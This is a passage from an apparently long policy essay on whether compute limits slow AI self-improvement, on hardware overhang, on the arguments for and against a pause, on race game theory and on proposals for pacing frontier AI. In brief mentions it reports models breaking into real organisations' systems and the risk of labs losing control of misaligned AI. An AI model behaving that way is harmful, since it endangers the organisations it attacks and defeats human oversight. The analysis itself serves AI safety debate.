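(½ × L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × K^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1 this becomes the square root of L × K. The table shows what happens when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

| σ | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | no increase | no increase |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| 0.83 | 10× | 32× |
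| 1 | 32× | no limit |
| 2.58 | 330× | no limit |

A value below 1 therefore rules out endless acceleration but not necessarily a large burst, as Tom Davidson of Forethought argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, using the value of 0.83. A thirtyfold speed-up would fit a decade of software progress into four months.

The weight given to compute also matters. If it is two-thirds, as OpenAI's spending suggests, a thousandfold rise in labour increases output only tenfold at σ = 1. On the same assumptions, Ho and Whitfill calculate that fixed compute cuts r by two-thirds, which puts all their estimates below 1. Their estimate for OpenAI falls to about 0.3. It would be about 0.7 if algorithmic efficiency grows 10× a year, Anson Ho's later best guess. It would pass 1 only if efficiency grows more than about 32× a year, towards the upper end of Ho's range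 of 2× to 50×.

### What company spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of AI companies. They collected 27 company-years of data on headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They then fitted two models to the same data.

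In the first, the inputs to research are labour and raw computing power. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. Buyers do this when one input can replace another, and the estimate of σ is 2.58.

The second model replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to frontier scale. Frontier training runs grew faster than computing got cheaper, so each of these experiments became more expensive relative to a researcher. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as buyers do with something they cannot replace. The estimate is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

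Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both results. The second estimate is especially vulnerable because assuming a fixed ratio keeps the number of frontier experiments constant in the data.

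The two models imply that compute is a bottleneck only if useful experiments must get larger as frontier models do. If experiments can stay the same size, better algorithms ease the shortage by themselves, since a company whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments of a given kind. Greater efficiency helps less if experiments must grow, because the company will use it to train a better frontier model, and testing ideas for that model takes as many chips as before.

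Chan and colleagues think the evidence on this is mixed. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at it. But some ideas look useless until someone tries them at scale.

### Improvements that depend on scale

Some important advances in language models came from such ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the efficiency gains in its extrapolation, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, which both help more at larger scale. The other changes tested each had similar benefits at every scale and together improved efficiency less than tenfold. Combining improvements also helped less than multiplying their separate effects predicted, with a measured gain of 7.9-fold over the older LSTM design instead of 21.7-fold.

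Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. Millions of automated researchers could then improve the algorithms for ever, but capability would stop rising once algorithmic quality matched the available compute.

In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discuss what this means for automated researchers with little computing power for experiments. If each of 20 million researchers gets a tiny share of the chips, none of them can test whether an idea works at scale. A company could instead have them debate which few ideas deserve a large test, in which case good judgment matters more than the number of researchers.

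This history is weaker evidence about a chip shortage than it first appears. A company that cannot get more chips in 2030 would still have far more than anyone had in 2026, and there may be undiscovered ideas that only work at that scale.

### Two economic models from autumn 2026

Earlier work mostly asked what would happen once AI did all the research. Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper appeared in September, offer a test that applies while people are still involved. They multiply three numbers and ask whether the product exceeds 1:

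- the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year
- the capability gained from better algorithms, about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's capability index for each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency
- the extra research effort that results from each additional point of capability

The third number, how much each point raises research productivity, is unknown. It has to be at least 15% for the product to exceed 1. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, the company's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive, which works out at 9% per point. At 15% per point, they would have been roughly ten times as productive.

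Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is getting stronger but is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They think the engineers' estimate is too high, which supports the "not yet", but the threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grows 10× a year and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the current figure. Their test is therefore more useful for showing companies what to measure than for deciding whether the feedback can already sustain itself.

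An acceleration could also be real but brief or limited to some kinds of work. If the low-level programs that run a model already use half of a chip's maximum speed, AI can make them at most twice as fast. AI might also become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without improving much at work that calls for judgment.

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) objects to treating many weak researchers as equal to one brilliant one. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research AI does per chip on those tasks, and argues that neither is enough alone. If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research output only about sixfold in the paper's model, because people still have to do the other half. At 90% of tasks, the limit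 is about 370-fold. But if AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, an AI company only spreads the same chips over more work.

A software intelligence explosion requires the returns to research on capability and on efficiency to both exceed 1. Tadepalli puts the return for capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), based on the growth of METR's time horizons, and the return for efficiency at only 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. That share rises from zero when efficiency improves slowest to 85% when it improves fastest, and the rate of efficiency improvement accounts for nearly half of the uncertainty about the outcome.

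The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so 49% is too high if experiments are a serious bottleneck. Tadepalli's more durable result is that the limiting factor is probably the cost of running the automated researchers, which depends directly on chips, rather than the automation of more research tasks, which gets most of the attention.

### Speed-ups inside the companies

AI already does much of the work at leading companies. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

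Measured speed-ups are smaller when the measure is closer to actual progress. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and engineers there reported a fourfold gain in productivity. But *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimates the company's AI progress is only about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which implies that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

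That pattern is to be expected if something other than labour limits research, but it is weak evidence about σ. Suppose AI makes labour four times as productive and compute has two-thirds of the weight. Research output then rises 1.3-fold at σ = 0.5, 1.6-fold at σ = 1 and 1.8-fold at σ = 2.58. METR's range is wide enough to include all three results. The three values of σ give very different predictions only once AI labour has grown much more, and by then an explosion might already have started.

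Making up for scarcer chips does not require an explosion, however. In the middle scenario for hardware, training compute grows 1.5× a year after 2030 instead of 5×. If algorithmic efficiency would otherwise improve 10× a year, it would have to improve 33× a year to keep effective compute growing at today's rate, which is only about 1.5 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. If it would otherwise improve 3× a year, it would have to improve 10× a year, or about 2.1 times as fast.

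AI's present contribution is within that range, so AI that does AI research could plausibly offset much of a slowdown in chip supply. But the arithmetic understates the difficulty, because Anthropic achieved its speed-up while its computing power was growing quickly. With fewer new chips, improvements that depend on scale would slow, and AI would have to compensate for that too.

### The forecasts that rest on this question

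Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project sharply revised their forecasts in November 2026 because of METR's estimate. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than do without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before the revision, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who most strongly expected rapid progress, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

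In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they prefer to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers, estimate how quickly that gain doubles, and extrapolate until AI coders are worth more than all human coders. This method, which puts a lot of weight on labour, is a reasonable way to predict when AI will be able to do the work. Predicting how much faster AI will then improve also requires an assumption about compute.

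Other forecasts are later. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumed in February that AI was making research labour 1.33 to 2 times as productive. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, as he explains in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Ege Erdil, who co-wrote several of the studies of computing limits, expects full automation at a median date of 2040.

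*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a debate that Patel hosted in late November. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Patel notes that the two agreed on more than expected, including that the world needs a plan in either case.

The main difference between the short and long forecasts is whether a surge in research labour can keep speeding up progress while other inputs grow slowly. A forecast of superintelligence within about a year of automated research depends on this being possible, since nobody can build many new chip factories in that time. If research also needs experiments at frontier scale, or data that AI cannot produce for itself, progress has to wait for them. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work by Erdil among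 the arguments that a lack of good data could hold AI back, but Davidson thinks data would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

Companies could test the premise directly. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper version that uses AI systems in place of human researchers. They also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

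## What do hardware limits imply for a pause?

Computing power will probably grow more slowly after 2030, and people disagree about what such limits imply for a pause. Some think nobody needs to slow AI down because it will stall before it becomes dangerous. Others think the limits make a slowdown possible, because governments can count scarce chips and cap how much computing a training run may use. Opponents of a pause warn that chips and methods would keep improving during one, and that developers would use all the improvements at once when it ended.

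### Will AI stall before it is dangerous?

In *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning Part 1*, published in 2023 soon after the release of GPT-4, the writer Brian Chau argues that it will. According to Chau, AI hardware improved mainly through parallelisation, or doing many calculations at once. Engineers gained a great deal by switching to graphics chips and writing low-level programs for machine learning, but they could make each of those gains only once. After that, more parallel computing mostly meant buying more hardware. Chau cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that training a dense model with 1 trillion parameters would cost about $300 million, while training one with 10 trillion would cost about $30 billion and take a million A100 chips more than two years.

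Chau concluded that progress was slowing or about to slow, and put the chance of AGI by 2043 below 5%. On this view, people who fear an uncontrollable superintelligence wrongly assume that growth will continue indefinitely, and the greater danger is that overregulation will end progress.

The cost estimate soon went out of date. Training the 10-trillion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That would now cost about $8 billion at $2 per H100-hour, and Colossus 2 could finish the run in about four months. No company has announced a run that large, yet models have become far more capable than GPT-4, partly because they use more computing on each answer.

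Even if Chau had been right about costs, AI could still be dangerous. High costs hold back new models, but existing ones stay in use, and running a model takes far less hardware than training it. GPT-4 took thousands of chips to train, but a commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* estimates that it can run on about eight. Models in 2026 have already broken into real organisations' systems. Nobody knows how much further AI can advance before it could cause a catastrophe, so we can't be confident that costs will stop its progress in time.

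Growth would also have to slow far more than current forecasts suggest. In the slow scenario for hardware, the compute used in the largest training run grows only ninefold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, effective compute still grows about 730-fold over those four years. With the same algorithmic progress, that growth would take 2.4 years if training compute kept growing 5× a year.

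### Capping what governments can count

Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which only a few companies make. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban that relies on this. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²² FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal capacity, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation, they would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A group with that many hidden chips could therefore train a model that requires approval without getting it, but could not quickly train a prohibited one.

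The weakness of such a plan is that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a dangerous ability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if algorithms improve 3× a year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Monitoring therefore has to cover many small sites from the start or expand every year.

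If an ability takes 10²⁷ FLOP today and the compute needed falls 3× a year, developers could reach it with a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP after about six years. At 10× a year, Anson Ho's best guess, it would take three years. Distilling an existing large model could shorten the time further.

A cap may also slow algorithmic progress. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a decade of better methods may have improved efficiency only 20-fold for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, or about 1.35× a year. At that rate, the same thousandfold reduction would take 23 years. But a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow runs a hundred million times larger, which is large enough to benefit from the methods that mattered most up to 2023. The cap would hold back only new methods that need still larger runs.

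Scher and colleagues accept that better algorithms would undermine a limit on computing alone, so they would also restrict research that advances frontier AI. Research is much harder to count than chips. Scarce hardware therefore makes a slowdown practical for some years, but a longer one depends on controlling research.

### Where the idea of overhang came from

An early version of the argument against waiting concerned the natural pace of invention rather than a ban. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) considers what would happen if hardware became powerful enough for human-level AI long before anyone knew how to program it. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) explains the reasoning. If the software is easy, somebody will build the first such AI as soon as the largest available computer can run it, and there will be no spare computers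 for more copies. If the software is hard, computers will keep improving until someone works it out, and its inventors can then immediately run many copies, or much faster ones.

Sandberg inferred that AI developed later would arrive more suddenly than AI developed earlier, leaving little time to make it safe. He mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, but asked who would want to do that.

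AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* still defines the term in roughly this way, as hardware that people can divert to powerful AI once the software exists. Later writers used the term in other ways. *Taboo “compute overhang”* criticizes this inconsistency and suggests measuring overhang by how far developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs, which is the meaning that matters for a pause.

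OpenAI used the idea in 2023 to argue for building AGI soon. In a plan quoted in the forum discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI considered short timelines with a slow transition safest, partly "due to less of a compute overhang". It also said that the most advanced developers might at some point have to agree to limit how fast they increase training compute. A commenter objected that Altman was also raising money to make more AI chips. Extra chips do not create an overhang if developers use them at once, but they would make one larger if a pause followed.

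### Belrose's case against a pause

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (September 2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose uses overhang to argue against a pause. Belrose reasons that developers align AI by trial and error, and that if each system is only slightly more powerful than the last, they can also use older, well-tested models to help align the new one. A sudden jump in ability leaves no time for this, and Belrose thinks such jumps account for almost all of the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

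A pause would make a jump more likely because most proposals would let hardware research continue. That research is hard to stop because graphics chips have many other uses. The chips' price-performance doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after 20 years. At the 1.49× a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, it would buy 54 times as much after ten years and about 2,900 times as much after 20. Existing models would also improve during the pause, since cheaper computing would let them generate and compare more ideas before answering.

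Governments could lift a pause gradually, but Belrose doubts they would do it well. Even if they did, the hardware developers could legally use would improve faster than it would have without a pause.

Belrose also expected a pause to drive AI work underground or into countries with looser rules, and to confine alignment research to models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose argues that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general AI to study and their theories achieved little. The objection about alignment research is weaker now, because a pause would leave researchers with the models of 2026, and Amodei thinks they can learn plenty from those. The hardware argument does not depend on which models exist when the pause begins.

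### A five-year cap in numbers

Suppose governments cap training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP for five years and then remove the cap. If developers' spending on their largest run stays the same, chips that improve 1.49× a year will let them buy about 7 times as much computing (1.49⁵). Better algorithms also make that computing more effective. Tadepalli uses a baseline of about 3× a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates between about 2.8× and 4×. At 3× a year, algorithms contribute a factor of 243 (3⁵) over the five years, so effective compute grows about 1,800-fold in total.

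The last column assumes that without a cap training compute would keep growing 5× a year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain while the cap lasts | Jump when it ends | Total gain | Gain over five years without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 7× | 7× | 3,100× |
| 2× | 32× | 7× | 230× | 100,000× |
| 3× | 243× | 7× | 1,800× | 760,000× |
| 10× | 100,000× | 7× | 730,000× | 310 million× |

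Most of the 1,800-fold gain would come gradually, because developers could still train new models with better methods under a cap on the size of training runs. Only the sevenfold hardware gain and the gains from any methods that work only in larger runs would come suddenly. At growth of 15× a year (5× from computing and 3× from algorithms), a sevenfold gain equals about nine months of progress.

A pause on training any new frontier model would create a much larger overhang. If research continued during the pause, developers could apply five years of improvements in algorithms and chips to their first new model. The whole 1,800-fold gain, equal to 2.8 years of progress, would then arrive at once. A stricter pause can therefore lead to a larger jump, unless it also stops the research.

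In both cases, developers would still have about 430 times less effective compute than without the restriction. If effective compute grows 15× a year, five years of restriction would cause a lasting delay of 2.2 years. If algorithmic efficiency grows 10× a year, the lasting delay would be only about a year and a half.

Constant spending is the least certain of these assumptions. Companies would probably keep buying chips to serve customers during a cap on training, and could switch them to training afterwards. Meta's Hyperion site, with its planned 3.7 million H100-equivalents, could complete a run of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months, a jump of more than 20-fold instead of sevenfold. A cap that did not limit chip purchases would therefore gain less time than the table suggests.

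### Could developers catch up that quickly?

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay from August 2023, argues that a pause would slow almost everything needed for AI progress to rebound afterward. Companies would invest less in chips, factories and research, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of the work missed during the pause would also have to be done in sequence, so extra money afterward would not complete it at once. The essay adds that overhang is a side effect of a pause, and that opponents of a pause need good evidence to conclude that it outweighs the delay itself.

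Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes for what could happen after a pause. Developers might immediately return to the level they would have reached without it, or they might resume at their old rate and stay behind by the full length of the pause. Stein-Perlman thinks the outcome would fall between the two. Developers learn from each training run how to do the next one, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if they had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Successful models also bring in revenue, data and talented staff, and a paused developer would have less of each.

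Given these replies, an instant return to trend is unlikely, but a dangerous rebound is still possible. After a five-year pause on all new frontier models, progress would be faster than before if developers made the 1,800-fold gain in less than 2.8 years. If they took two years, effective compute would grow 42× a year instead of 15×. They could replace the chips in existing data centres instead of waiting for new ones, and they could test many new algorithms in small runs during the pause.

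The point about lower investment is strongest for a ban that shrinks the whole AI industry. It is much weaker for a cap on training alone, because chip makers could still sell to companies that run existing models for hundreds of millions of users. A pause would also have to limit chip-making or chip purchases to prevent a hardware overhang.

A rising cap would also help. If governments released five years of hardware progress evenly over the next five years, while chips kept improving 1.49× a year, the largest training runs would grow about 2.2× a year. Belrose is right that this is faster than chips alone would improve, but it is less than half of today's rate of 5× a year. Lifting the cap suddenly would be much riskier, so the rules for ending a pause matter as much as its length.

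### Did other restricted technologies rebound?

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes Jeffrey Heninger's search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event stopped a technology and progress then caught up. He found only one partial example, the land speed record. The Second World War halted record attempts in 1939, and speeds hardly rose until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and a jet-powered car broke the record that year. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to the earlier trend.

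Other restrictions did not lead to a rebound:

- The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industrial methods improved and other countries kept producing it. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in costs, but Heninger found no reliable cost data.
- Scientists halted experiments that combine DNA from different organisms in 1974. A conference at Asilomar replaced the ban with strict guidelines the next year, and the rules are still tighter than before 1974.
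- Nuclear power was getting cheaper in the 1960s until safety rules raised its cost. Its supporters hope that looser rules would bring prices back down, but do not expect them to leap to where the old trend would have led.

Progress in optical cables did pause and then catch up, but the pause came from a technical problem that needed three simultaneous improvements. A forum discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* also considered the United States navy between the world wars. The fleet's growth looked somewhat like a rebound, but other great powers' navies showed no such pattern, and a navy's size depends mostly on how threatened a country feels.

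Heninger suggests that rebounds are rare because governments seldom repeal a ban completely, and because investors and talented people leave a field that faces one. Those are good reasons to doubt that AI would return to its old trend after a long pause. They give less reason to doubt a rebound after a pause that governments end on schedule, since few such pauses have happened.

The land speed record is a rare case, but it may also be a better guide to AI than that suggests. Jet engines improved during the pause because air forces and airlines wanted them. AI chips would likewise improve during a cap on training, because companies would want them for inference. Record-breaking cars attracted little money, but AI companies would have strong reasons to use better chips as soon as the rules allowed.

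Restraint is more common than rebounds. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* finds a surprisingly varied record of delay, including for technologies once considered inevitable. It argues that researchers probably underestimate how common restraint is, because undeployed technologies are hard to study. The record suggests that a long restriction on AI is possible, though not that it would be easy or wise.

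### Before or after hardware growth slows?

A cap delays AI more if it begins while training budgets are still growing quickly. The table compares two five-year caps, each of which holds spending on the largest training run constant. Both comparisons use the middle scenario for hardware, in which chips improve 1.4× a year and budgets stop growing quickly at the end of 2029, and assume that algorithms improve 3× a year.

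| Start of the cap | Growth in training compute without it | Hardware jump when it ends | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 84× | 5× | 1.8 years |
| End of 2030 | 9× | 5× | 4 months |

The early cap works better because it prevents several years of larger budgets. By 2030 budgets grow only 1.1× a year, so the later cap prevents little, and most progress comes from improvements in algorithms, which a limit on training compute does not stop.

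Waiting does have one advantage if chips themselves improve more slowly. At 1.22× a year, the hardware jump after five years would be less than threefold. But the world would have several times as many chips by then, so monitoring would be harder. Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes hardware more likely to spread beyond the reach of any agreement.

The better time for a pause or a rising cap is before hardware growth slows, unless researchers need a nearly finished AGI to learn from, as Bostrom assumes when he advises hurrying first. A slowdown that began in the 2030s would have to limit research as well as computing, and by then AI systems might be doing most of that research.

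## Could a slowdown hold among rival companies and countries?

A cap or a pause works only if every developer near the frontier follows it, and each fears falling behind a rival that ignores it. Whether two countries can overcome this fear depends on how much worse they think a catastrophe would be than falling behind, and on how well each can check what the other is doing.

### The race as a game

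Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe two countries that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. A country that wins safely scores 1. If its rival wins safely, it scores 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing, and at W = 0 it does as well as the winner. If the winner loses control of its AI, both countries score −C. Each country's expected score is

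P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

Here s is the chance that the country would keep control of its AI after winning, and s′ is the corresponding chance for its rival. The paper sets this chance at 100% for a country that pauses and 85% for one that races, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Racing also makes a country more likely to win. If two equally capable countries make the same choice, each wins half the time. In the paper's first example, a country that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time.

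The table gives country A's expected score in that example, where W is 1. Country B's scores mirror it.

| Country A | Country B | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, A does better by racing whatever B does, although both would be better off if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is roughly the situation critics of a pause usually have in mind. When C is 3, either a mutual pause or a mutual race can last, because A no longer gains by racing if B pauses, but pausing alone is still the worst outcome. When C is 10, A should pause even if B races.

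A mutual pause serves a country's own interest if

C ≥ (W / r) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

where r is the risk from racing (0.15), B is the speed advantage from racing (1.5 in the example), and q is the chance that the rival wins if both make the same choice. For two equal countries with W = 1, the threshold is about 1.6. Pausing alone requires a C of about 8.9.

A threshold of 1.6 seems low, since most people would consider the loss of civilisation far more than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. But leaders also have to believe that the danger comes from racing. With the same speed advantage, the threshold would rise to 6.8 if racing carried a 5% risk, and to 38 if it carried a 1% risk. If a pause left a 5% risk instead of removing all danger, the original threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7. The threshold also depends on beliefs about winning. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins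 implies a W close to 1, whereas at W = 0.7 the threshold falls to 0.8.

Trust also matters when C lies between the two thresholds. A should pause if it thinks B is at least 48% likely to pause too when C = 3, or at least 79% likely when C = 2. Inspections therefore do not have to be perfect, but they have to be better when leaders are less worried.

Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders are becoming more worried, citing open letters, polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. These are good evidence of growing concern but weak evidence that C has passed the threshold in Washington or Beijing. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. The game also has only two players, who choose once, and it ends when one of them succeeds.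 Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would make a pause harder to sustain.

### Rules for American companies

Rival companies face much the same choice, but a government can change it by law. Amodei's November plan would do this for American companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises its five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
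- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, with the power to block internal training as well as releases.
- Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
- Companies would wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- Models that reached certain capability thresholds could not go ahead without matching gains in safety.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should mostly be free to go further than federal law, and that companies should remain liable for negligent harm even if they follow the rules.

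The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. But Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that researchers would carry on during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Each wait therefore sets a company back by less than 60 days, though the delays add up over several generations of models.

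The fifth principle may be the hardest to apply. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgments while companies pressured them, so dangerous work might continue with official approval. METR's finding that Anthropic's risk report could not confidently rule out misalignment supports this objection. Westover works with the AI Futures Project, whose members prefer rules about quantities auditors can measure.

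*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power and let independent auditors check. In its example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable. A cap would reduce that share and leave more for customers and safety research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes making companies publish nearly all the code and results from the computing power set aside for safety, to stop them from passing off other work as safety research. It also suggests letting companies automate research only with models that finished training about nine months earlier, a much longer wait than Amodei's.

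OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed shared limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and is generally lower for more capable models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such limits would help but would be easy to get around. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text worse but could still be extremely capable. Pachocki notes that the measure does not capture progress made after the first stage of training.

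### What voluntary steps achieve

Anthropic has slowed some of its work without a law requiring it. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. The delay was meant to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety projects from teams that advance its models. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after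 training each such model before using it for research on capabilities.

The AI Futures Project estimated how much time different measures would gain. For the two waits, it generously assumed that companies would apply them to every improved model.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
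| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | about a year |

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gets the figure of 2 to 3 days from a simulation of how AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Delaying one pretraining run does not stop that research. Staff and existing models keep looking for better methods, and the company can use what they find when the run begins. The main loss is that the next model starts helping with research later. Research running about 5 to 7% slower for six weeks would cause the same delay. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates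 the delay.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies again with each new model. Gould and Bostock used the same group's simulation and found that the wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. All these estimates depend on how much AI labour speeds up research. If research is limited mainly by chips for experiments, a wait would achieve less than the table suggests, and a cap on research computing would achieve more.

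Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the simulation, since a delay can erase much of one company's lead while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. The estimate also doesn't measure how much safer the next model will be. If the six weeks lead to much better protection against theft, they could be worthwhile even though they slow AI down by only a few days.

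In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If a model that nobody could stop is six generations away, six waits would delay it by at most 84 days. He objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too, and thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop unconditionally. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Another commenter pointed out that the company was taking several other costly steps, such as moving researchers to safety work.

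Some critics want AI to go faster and oppose any slowdown. Parekh reports that Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, disagreed with the September call and that Washington dismissed it as a hoax. Investors seem less troubled, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November essay.

Amodei hopes competition for staff will spread voluntary steps. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices influenced them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practices. Mowshowitz likes the method but thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low. The wait shows the limits of this approach, since Anthropic adopted 14 days by itself but wants the law to impose 60 to 90 days on everyone.

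### Is the American lead long enough?

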